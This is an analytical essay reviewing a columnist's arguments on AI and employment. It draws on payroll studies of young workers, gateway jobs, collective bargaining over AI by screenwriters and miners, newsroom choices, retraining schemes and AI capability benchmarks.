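In the month of O'Connor's column, her colleague Clara Murray found no link yet between AI exposure and young people's jobs, FlowingData reported. The following month, three Stanford economists found one in American payroll records. Their August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest, a fall of about 19 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to the others.

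Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers are no more likely than before to part with young staff in exposed jobs, but they are hiring fewer of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help them do the work, employment is flat or rising, especially among older workers. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent across all occupations. So far this supports O'Connor against forecasts of mass job losses, though the drop in hiring still hurts young people looking for a first job.

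Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed and tried to remove the influence of other differences, with these results for people aged 22 to 25:

| Difference taken into account | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower |
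| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Scope for working from home | 15 points lower |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower |

Higher interest rates are an obvious possible explanation because the US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the jobs most sensitive to rates are in fields such as construction, where AI can do little, and the gap among young workers kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office jobs.

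The end of the post-pandemic hiring boom explains more. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when their lead over the least exposed grew by about 13 percentage points. They have since lost about 30 points, of which the end of the boom accounts for roughly 13 and leaves 17 unexplained. Removing technology companies from the data makes little difference, so the end of their hiring spree is not the main cause either.

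Offshoring is harder to rule out. People abroad can often do remote work for less, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young people's employment also weakened in the jobs in this group that were more exposed to AI. But two other economists, Lambert and Schindler, used online profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI.

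The share of graduates matters most and is the hardest result to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason, AI's effect is nearer 9 points than 18. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. With all three differences taken into account, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

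There are two further reasons for caution. National survey data from 2022 to 2024 show a gap of only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records over a similar period. And when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how well each firm was doing, the decline became significant only in 2024, so at least part of the earlier fall had other causes. AI is probably reducing the hiring of beginners in some office jobs, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

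### From receptionist to customer service

People without degrees also need a first step into office work. In April 2026, the Financial Times newsletter *Will AI make it harder for non-graduates to climb the jobs ladder?* discussed gateway jobs, from which these workers move into better-paid white-collar work. In his part of the newsletter, Burn-Murdoch described a study by Justin Heck and Mark Muro for two American non-profits, Opportunity@Work and the Brookings Institution. Heck and Muro estimated that more than 23 million American workers without degrees had reached higher-paid jobs through gateway jobs over the past decade.

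A receptionist can move to customer service, learn skills there that other employers value, and later become a sales representative or a personnel assistant. If AI takes over customer service, receptionists lose that next step, and companies have fewer experienced candidates for sales jobs.

AI can considerably reduce hiring even if no agent loses a job. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents, 30 of whom leave each year. AI raises their output by 15 per cent, the average gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among customer-support agents, and the number of calls stays the same. The centre now needs 87 agents, so that year it hires 17 people instead of 30. A 13 per cent reduction in staff therefore means 43 per cent fewer vacancies. With AI, the receptionist would learn the job faster but have more difficulty getting hired.

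O'Connor replied that economists had long told a similar story about computers hollowing out the middle of the labour market, yet some of those jobs survived and still help people move up. In Britain, about one in eight young people without degrees has a degree-level job, often in personnel, sales or retail management. She thought it "plausible and worrying" that AI would remove these remaining steps, but she also cited Autor's more hopeful argument. In her view, the early evidence from software did not support Autor, because AI seemed to be raising demand for the most skilled and experienced people. She added that it was still early and that other occupations might not follow the same pattern.

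The payroll records support her claim about beginners more than her claim about experienced staff. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent, but it grew at similar rates in less exposed ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger likewise found that senior employment at firms with AI was already growing faster before 2023 and did not speed up afterwards. So far, experienced people have mostly escaped the decline, but these findings don't show that they have gained from AI.

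Her caution about other occupations was sensible, but the pattern extends beyond software. The gap among young workers is almost unchanged when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. In exposed jobs that employ few graduates, including many gateway jobs, the gap extends to workers up to the age of 30, so experience may protect workers there less than it protects graduates.

The wider job market for people without degrees looks healthier. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?* (Guastella, 2026) discusses an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, which found that this market may be their best in years. But a good supply of manual jobs does not help a receptionist who wants to move up in an office.

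### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

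The estimate of 1.5 million jobs is the gap between actual employment and its pre-pandemic trend. It includes the effect of anything that has slowed office hiring since then, so it is not a count of jobs destroyed by AI. The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, also has AI and technology companies among its partners, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

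In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job adverts was between 3 and 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed in the broader economy. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously explain that difference.

The lack of mass dismissals supports O'Connor's view. But a job that a firm never advertises is also a loss, and control over the tools at work does not help someone who cannot get hired.

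Employers give a more positive account. *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, from the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, surveyed nearly 1,500 American executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages count employers rather than jobs, so a company that hired two more receptionists counts as much as a bank that hired 200 fewer analysts.

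## Who decides how AI is used at work

In June 2026, the month her book came out, O'Connor argued in a Financial Times essay that people think too much about what AI will be able to do and too little about what they want it to do. The Irish Times reprinted the essay under a headline that began *Yes, AI could steal your job* and continued with the question of whether it should.

### Can and ought

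O'Connor takes this distinction from Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created Eliza, one of the first chatbots, in the mid-1960s. In 1966 researchers at Stanford proposed using a similar program for psychotherapy and estimated that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled on principle. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to take over some human functions even if they become capable of them, and he called cataloguing what they would and would not be able to do a "sterile exercise".

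O'Connor sees the same exercise in today's studies of exposure, which variously estimate the number of jobs at stake as 40 per cent of the world's total, 300 million or 92 million. Because they measure only what AI can do, they encourage the idea that the technology will determine the outcome. The usual metaphor of AI as a tsunami reinforces that idea, since sensible people work out where a tsunami will land and prepare to compensate the victims, and only a fool tries to stop it. It also makes technology executives look like weathermen who deserve thanks for the warning, rather than people whose decisions others might contest.

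But O'Connor objects that people can influence technology, unlike the weather. Laws, employers, customers and the balance of power in a workplace all affect how firms use technology, which she calls "a simple matter of fact". Since people are already making these decisions, she wants more of them to take part and to ask what AI ought to do.

She admits she has used the wave metaphor herself. Her July 2025 Financial Times column opened with a wave approaching a dark beach and ended by advising governments to make sure everyone could swim, which would help people survive the wave but not change it.

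O'Connor is right that people decide how a firm uses AI, but this only partly supports her argument, because those people may not work with it themselves. Someone at Petr Čermoch's agency chose to switch to post-editing, and Čermoch had little or no say in it. O'Connor also borrows Weizenbaum's question but doesn't offer much of an answer. He named the therapist's job as one he thought no computer should do, while she mostly leaves the answer to negotiation. That is reasonable, but it gives little guidance when viewers want cheap subtitles and translators want to write good ones.

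### Radiologists and reporters

Radiology is O'Connor's main example of a forecast that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. She says there are more radiologists now than there were then. She points out that they do much besides reading scans and that people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. Insurers are also nervous about fully autonomous systems, which could make mistakes far faster than a radiologist could.

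Only the insurers' caution is a decision of the kind her essay is about. The rest depends on how much of the job AI can do. Suppose reading takes half of the work on each scan, and AI halves the reading time. The work per scan falls by a quarter, so a hospital must do a third more scans to keep all its radiologists busy. If AI does all the reading, the hospital must do twice as many. The radiology example therefore gives good reason to distrust forecasts based on a list of tasks, but it is weaker evidence that people chose the result.

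O'Connor's comparison of two newsrooms comes closer to showing that how AI is used is a choice. Some local journalists in Cleveland, Ohio, have learned that AI will now write their stories, while the FT has said that people will continue to write its articles. Both newsrooms have access to the same technology, and she attributes the difference to their business models, the people in charge and the customers they have to please.

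*Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) describes how the FT uses AI. Liz Lohn was the FT's product director for AI when they wrote it. The FT used AI to help moderate readers' comments, offered subscribers a chatbot that searches its archive, and was testing tools for research and summaries. It labels a feature more prominently if no journalist checks the output, partly to protect readers' trust. Lohn and Simon interviewed 12 people, most of them senior, in editorial, product, data and communications roles. Their list of roles doesn't include a reporter. As far as these accounts show, managers decided how AI would be used at both the FT and the Cleveland newsroom. O'Connor and her colleagues have been luckier in their managers and customers than the journalists in Cleveland, but that doesn't give them bargaining power.

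### Screenwriters, miners and lorry drivers

Hollywood's screenwriters did have bargaining power. ChatGPT came out shortly before their union, the Writers Guild of America, was due to negotiate with the studios. O'Connor told Allen that the writers feared a studio would feed its old scripts into a program, hand writers the resulting draft and pay them much less to polish it, as agencies had already done to translators. She said the writers did not expect AI to replace them.

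After a long strike in 2023, the writers won an agreement that, in O'Connor's summary, let them decide when and how to use AI and prevented studios from using it to cut their pay. The Guild described the terms a little more narrowly. A studio could not require writers to use AI and had to disclose any AI-generated material it gave them, but writers needed the studio's consent to use AI.

O'Connor is impatient with forecasts, but the writers succeeded by acting on one. However, their forecast was about a job they knew well, and they made it early enough to use it. One lesson they passed on to her was that workers should negotiate while the technology is still nowhere near as good as they are.

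The Swedish miners negotiated under co-determination, which requires an employer to hold talks with its workers before changing how they work. Their company wanted to track everyone underground in real time, and the miners worried about surveillance. The company eventually asked its supplier to develop anonymous tags, which show where people are but identify them only in an emergency. This is O'Connor's strongest example because the negotiation changed the technology itself.

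Few office workers could copy either group. O'Connor notes that Hollywood is one of the few places in America where a union bargains with a whole industry at once. Many employers elsewhere tell their staff that the change is coming whether they like it or not. People without formal rights sometimes win, though. Marston contrasts the miners with drivers at Tesco's depot in Dagenham, who did not feel consulted about plans for AI cameras in their cabs. The drivers started a petition and forced the company to reconsider. Workers can also act individually, as some of the translators O'Connor met have done by selling directly to clients instead of through an agency.

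Office work is easier to move than the work of Tesco's drivers in Dagenham or of miners, who have to be where the ore is. Even film production has moved, with studios taking a lot of work from Los Angeles to cheaper places. O'Connor concedes that many people think the Hollywood strike was bad for the industry as a whole, though she says the strikes were not the only reason work moved. Competition limits well-meaning employers too. A subtitling agency that went back to its old rates would have to compete with rivals that had not.

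In a speech that O'Connor quotes, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that commercial and geopolitical pressures on AI companies can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for outside critics. O'Connor takes this as a reason for everyone else to get involved. It is also a reason to doubt that bargaining firm by firm will be enough. She cites the early Factory Acts, which restricted child labour in Britain's mills, as an example of a society eventually acting. Those laws also bound competing mills, so an owner who complied did not have to fear being undercut by a neighbour who employed children for longer hours.

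### When young people stay away

Forecasts can change what they predict. In a July 2026 column, published in The Straits Times as *If you think your profession is dying, it could soon be gone*, O'Connor wrote about the teamsters, Americans who drove horse-drawn wagons. Thomas Edison predicted in 1895 that motor vehicles would sooner or later take over in the larger cities, but commercial trucks did not become widespread until after the First World War. In the meantime, young people chose other work and the teamster workforce aged.

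*Obsolescence Rents*, by the economist Kevin Lang and co-authors, found that the number of teamsters fell while their wages rose, and that both then collapsed. The Boston broadcaster GBH (2024) explained the paper's theory using the example of today's truck drivers, who do not know when self-driving trucks will replace them. If a trade has ten years left, a 57-year-old can finish a career in it, but a 22-year-old would have to start again at 32. Young people stay away, so employers have to raise pay, which attracts older workers from worse jobs. The higher pay may also give employers another reason to automate, which would bring the decline sooner.

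*Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that some Americans are now leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades because they fear AI. They cannot know whether they are guessing correctly, as the young people who avoided driving horses did, or making a mistake like anyone who took Hinton's advice and gave up on radiology. Starting salaries offer a rough test of why an occupation is losing young people. If young people are avoiding it, salaries should rise as employers compete for those who still apply. If employers want fewer beginners, salaries should stagnate or fall.

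By November O'Connor thought policymakers had been worrying about the wrong people. In *مشكلة الذكاء الاصطناعي التي نخشاها ليست التي نواجهها* ("The AI problem we fear is not the one we face"), an Arabic translation of her column, O'Connor (2026) argued that threatened trades usually shrink because fewer people join them. She cited Hilary Vipond's research on Victorian shoemaking, where machines caused entry to the hand trade to collapse but did not drive out existing shoemakers in large numbers. She thought the recent fall in hiring of beginners looked like the same process.

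This led her to qualify her earlier praise for a Swedish training scheme. Since 2022, Swedish workers have been able to take leave to study on 80 per cent of their salary, up to a limit. They choose the course but must show that it will strengthen their position in the labour market. O'Connor liked this freedom because workers are often the first to see danger or opportunity in their own field. Officials had guessed badly when they backed "coal to code" courses, which were meant to retrain unemployed American miners as programmers.

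By July 2025 the Swedish scheme had attracted 136,000 applications, according to a trade union official quoted by O'Connor. That is evidence of demand, but it does not show how many applicants found better jobs. O'Connor wrote in November that the scheme is open only to people aged 27 to 63, so it offers nothing to the young people who now seem most at risk. She suggested closer links between education and employers, and more security for young people who start businesses.

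Co-determination has a similar gap, which O'Connor does not mention. People a firm never hired are not represented in the negotiations. A union could even protect all its members by agreeing that the company will stop hiring.

### Changes that nobody negotiates

In offices, it is often unclear who decided how AI is used. O'Connor (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدشّن حقبة «التعدي الوظيفي»* ("AI ushers in the era of 'job encroachment'"), described people who use AI to do work that used to belong to their colleagues. She cited an OpenAI analysis of about 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages. About 17 per cent concerned tasks from another occupation, such as fixing software or writing marketing copy, and 22 per cent concerned the user's own specialism. The rest concerned general tasks such as writing emails.

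O'Connor's most telling case is an advertising team that Jana Retkowsky, Ella Hafermalz and Marleen Huysman observed at a Dutch media company. The creative director used to sketch rough ideas, and designers and photographers then helped develop the one the client chose. With the image generator Midjourney, the director could start with something that already looked finished, and the others had to try to reproduce it. Retkowsky told O'Connor that the directors loved their new independence and had no intention of taking anyone's work, which made it harder for their colleagues to complain. A right to negotiate with the employer is of limited use here, since the employer may not have proposed the change.

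That autumn, O'Connor advised office workers to spend less time at their desks. In a column reprinted in The Straits Times as *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026), she responded to Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, who had said in February that AI would fully automate most of the tasks people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months. O'Connor called the prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful", because it made her think about how much professional work happens away from the screen.

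O'Connor (2026), in *اجتماع واحد يومياً يبقي الروبوتات بعيداً*, the Arabic version of the same column, cited a Norwegian study in which meetings took up 12 per cent of working hours and firms with higher revenue and pay held more of them. Those firms may hold more meetings because they are larger and harder to coordinate, and 12 per cent of a 40-hour week is less than five hours. O'Connor also argued that in meetings people persuade each other and share unwritten knowledge that AI cannot look up. Her advice to have lunch with a source or a colleague instead of a sandwich at the desk suits a journalist better than a payroll clerk.

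Seven weeks later she gave a reason to doubt that meetings offer much protection. In *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟* ("Do we really want machines standing behind our backs at work?"), O'Connor (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees spend 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago. But the company discourages unrecorded meetings and private messages, because its AI agents cannot follow them. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has built an agent that works with staff only in open channels.

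Recording everything has advantages, particularly for new employees, who could use the system to draw on the company's knowledge. It also lets AI absorb unwritten knowledge, the lack of which O'Connor had described as a weakness of AI. She warned that this would shift power within firms, and that a company should be wary of handing so much knowledge to a system it doesn't own. The miners had won the right not to be identified, whereas these office workers are under pressure to make themselves as visible as possible. O'Connor thinks many will keep talking in private, so the agents' information about the organisation will gradually become misleading. She writes her columns on her own device and pastes them into the FT's publishing software at the end, so that nobody can see her drafts.

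### How much office work AI can do

Workers can bargain over AI only while their employer still needs them, and that period may be shorter than O'Connor assumes. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

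A freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a file, so the index leaves out most of the meetings and coordination that O'Connor's argument relies on. It is less informative about project managers than about freelancers like Čermoch, who also have the least bargaining power.

Tests by the research group Epoch AI, also from November 2026, had less favourable results. Epoch tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An employer with Epoch's standards still needs people, but one that lowers its standards, as the subtitling agencies did, can use models that are not as good as its staff.

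Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027. Epoch's results suggest that is too early for AI to do most computer work to a professional standard. But the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months makes O'Connor's phrase "profoundly incorrect" sound overconfident, especially since much of her column was about tasks away from the computer, which Suleyman's prediction did not cover.

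In July O'Connor told Allen, in an interview published the following month, that AI "so far can't really come up with good new ideas". That remark was soon out of date. In September OpenAI published a solution, found by about 10,000 AI agents, to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician says the company took up a method from his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

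O'Connor was talking about film and advertising, where a computer can't check whether an idea is good the way it can check a proof. AI's results in mathematics don't show that it can write a film worth watching, but they do make it unwise for anyone to rely on AI's lack of ideas to protect their job. Her June essay doesn't depend on AI lacking ideas, because a studio can still choose to have people write its films even when a machine could. But as the machine's scripts improve, the studio will give up more money by keeping its writers, and the writers will find it harder to win another agreement like the one in 2023.
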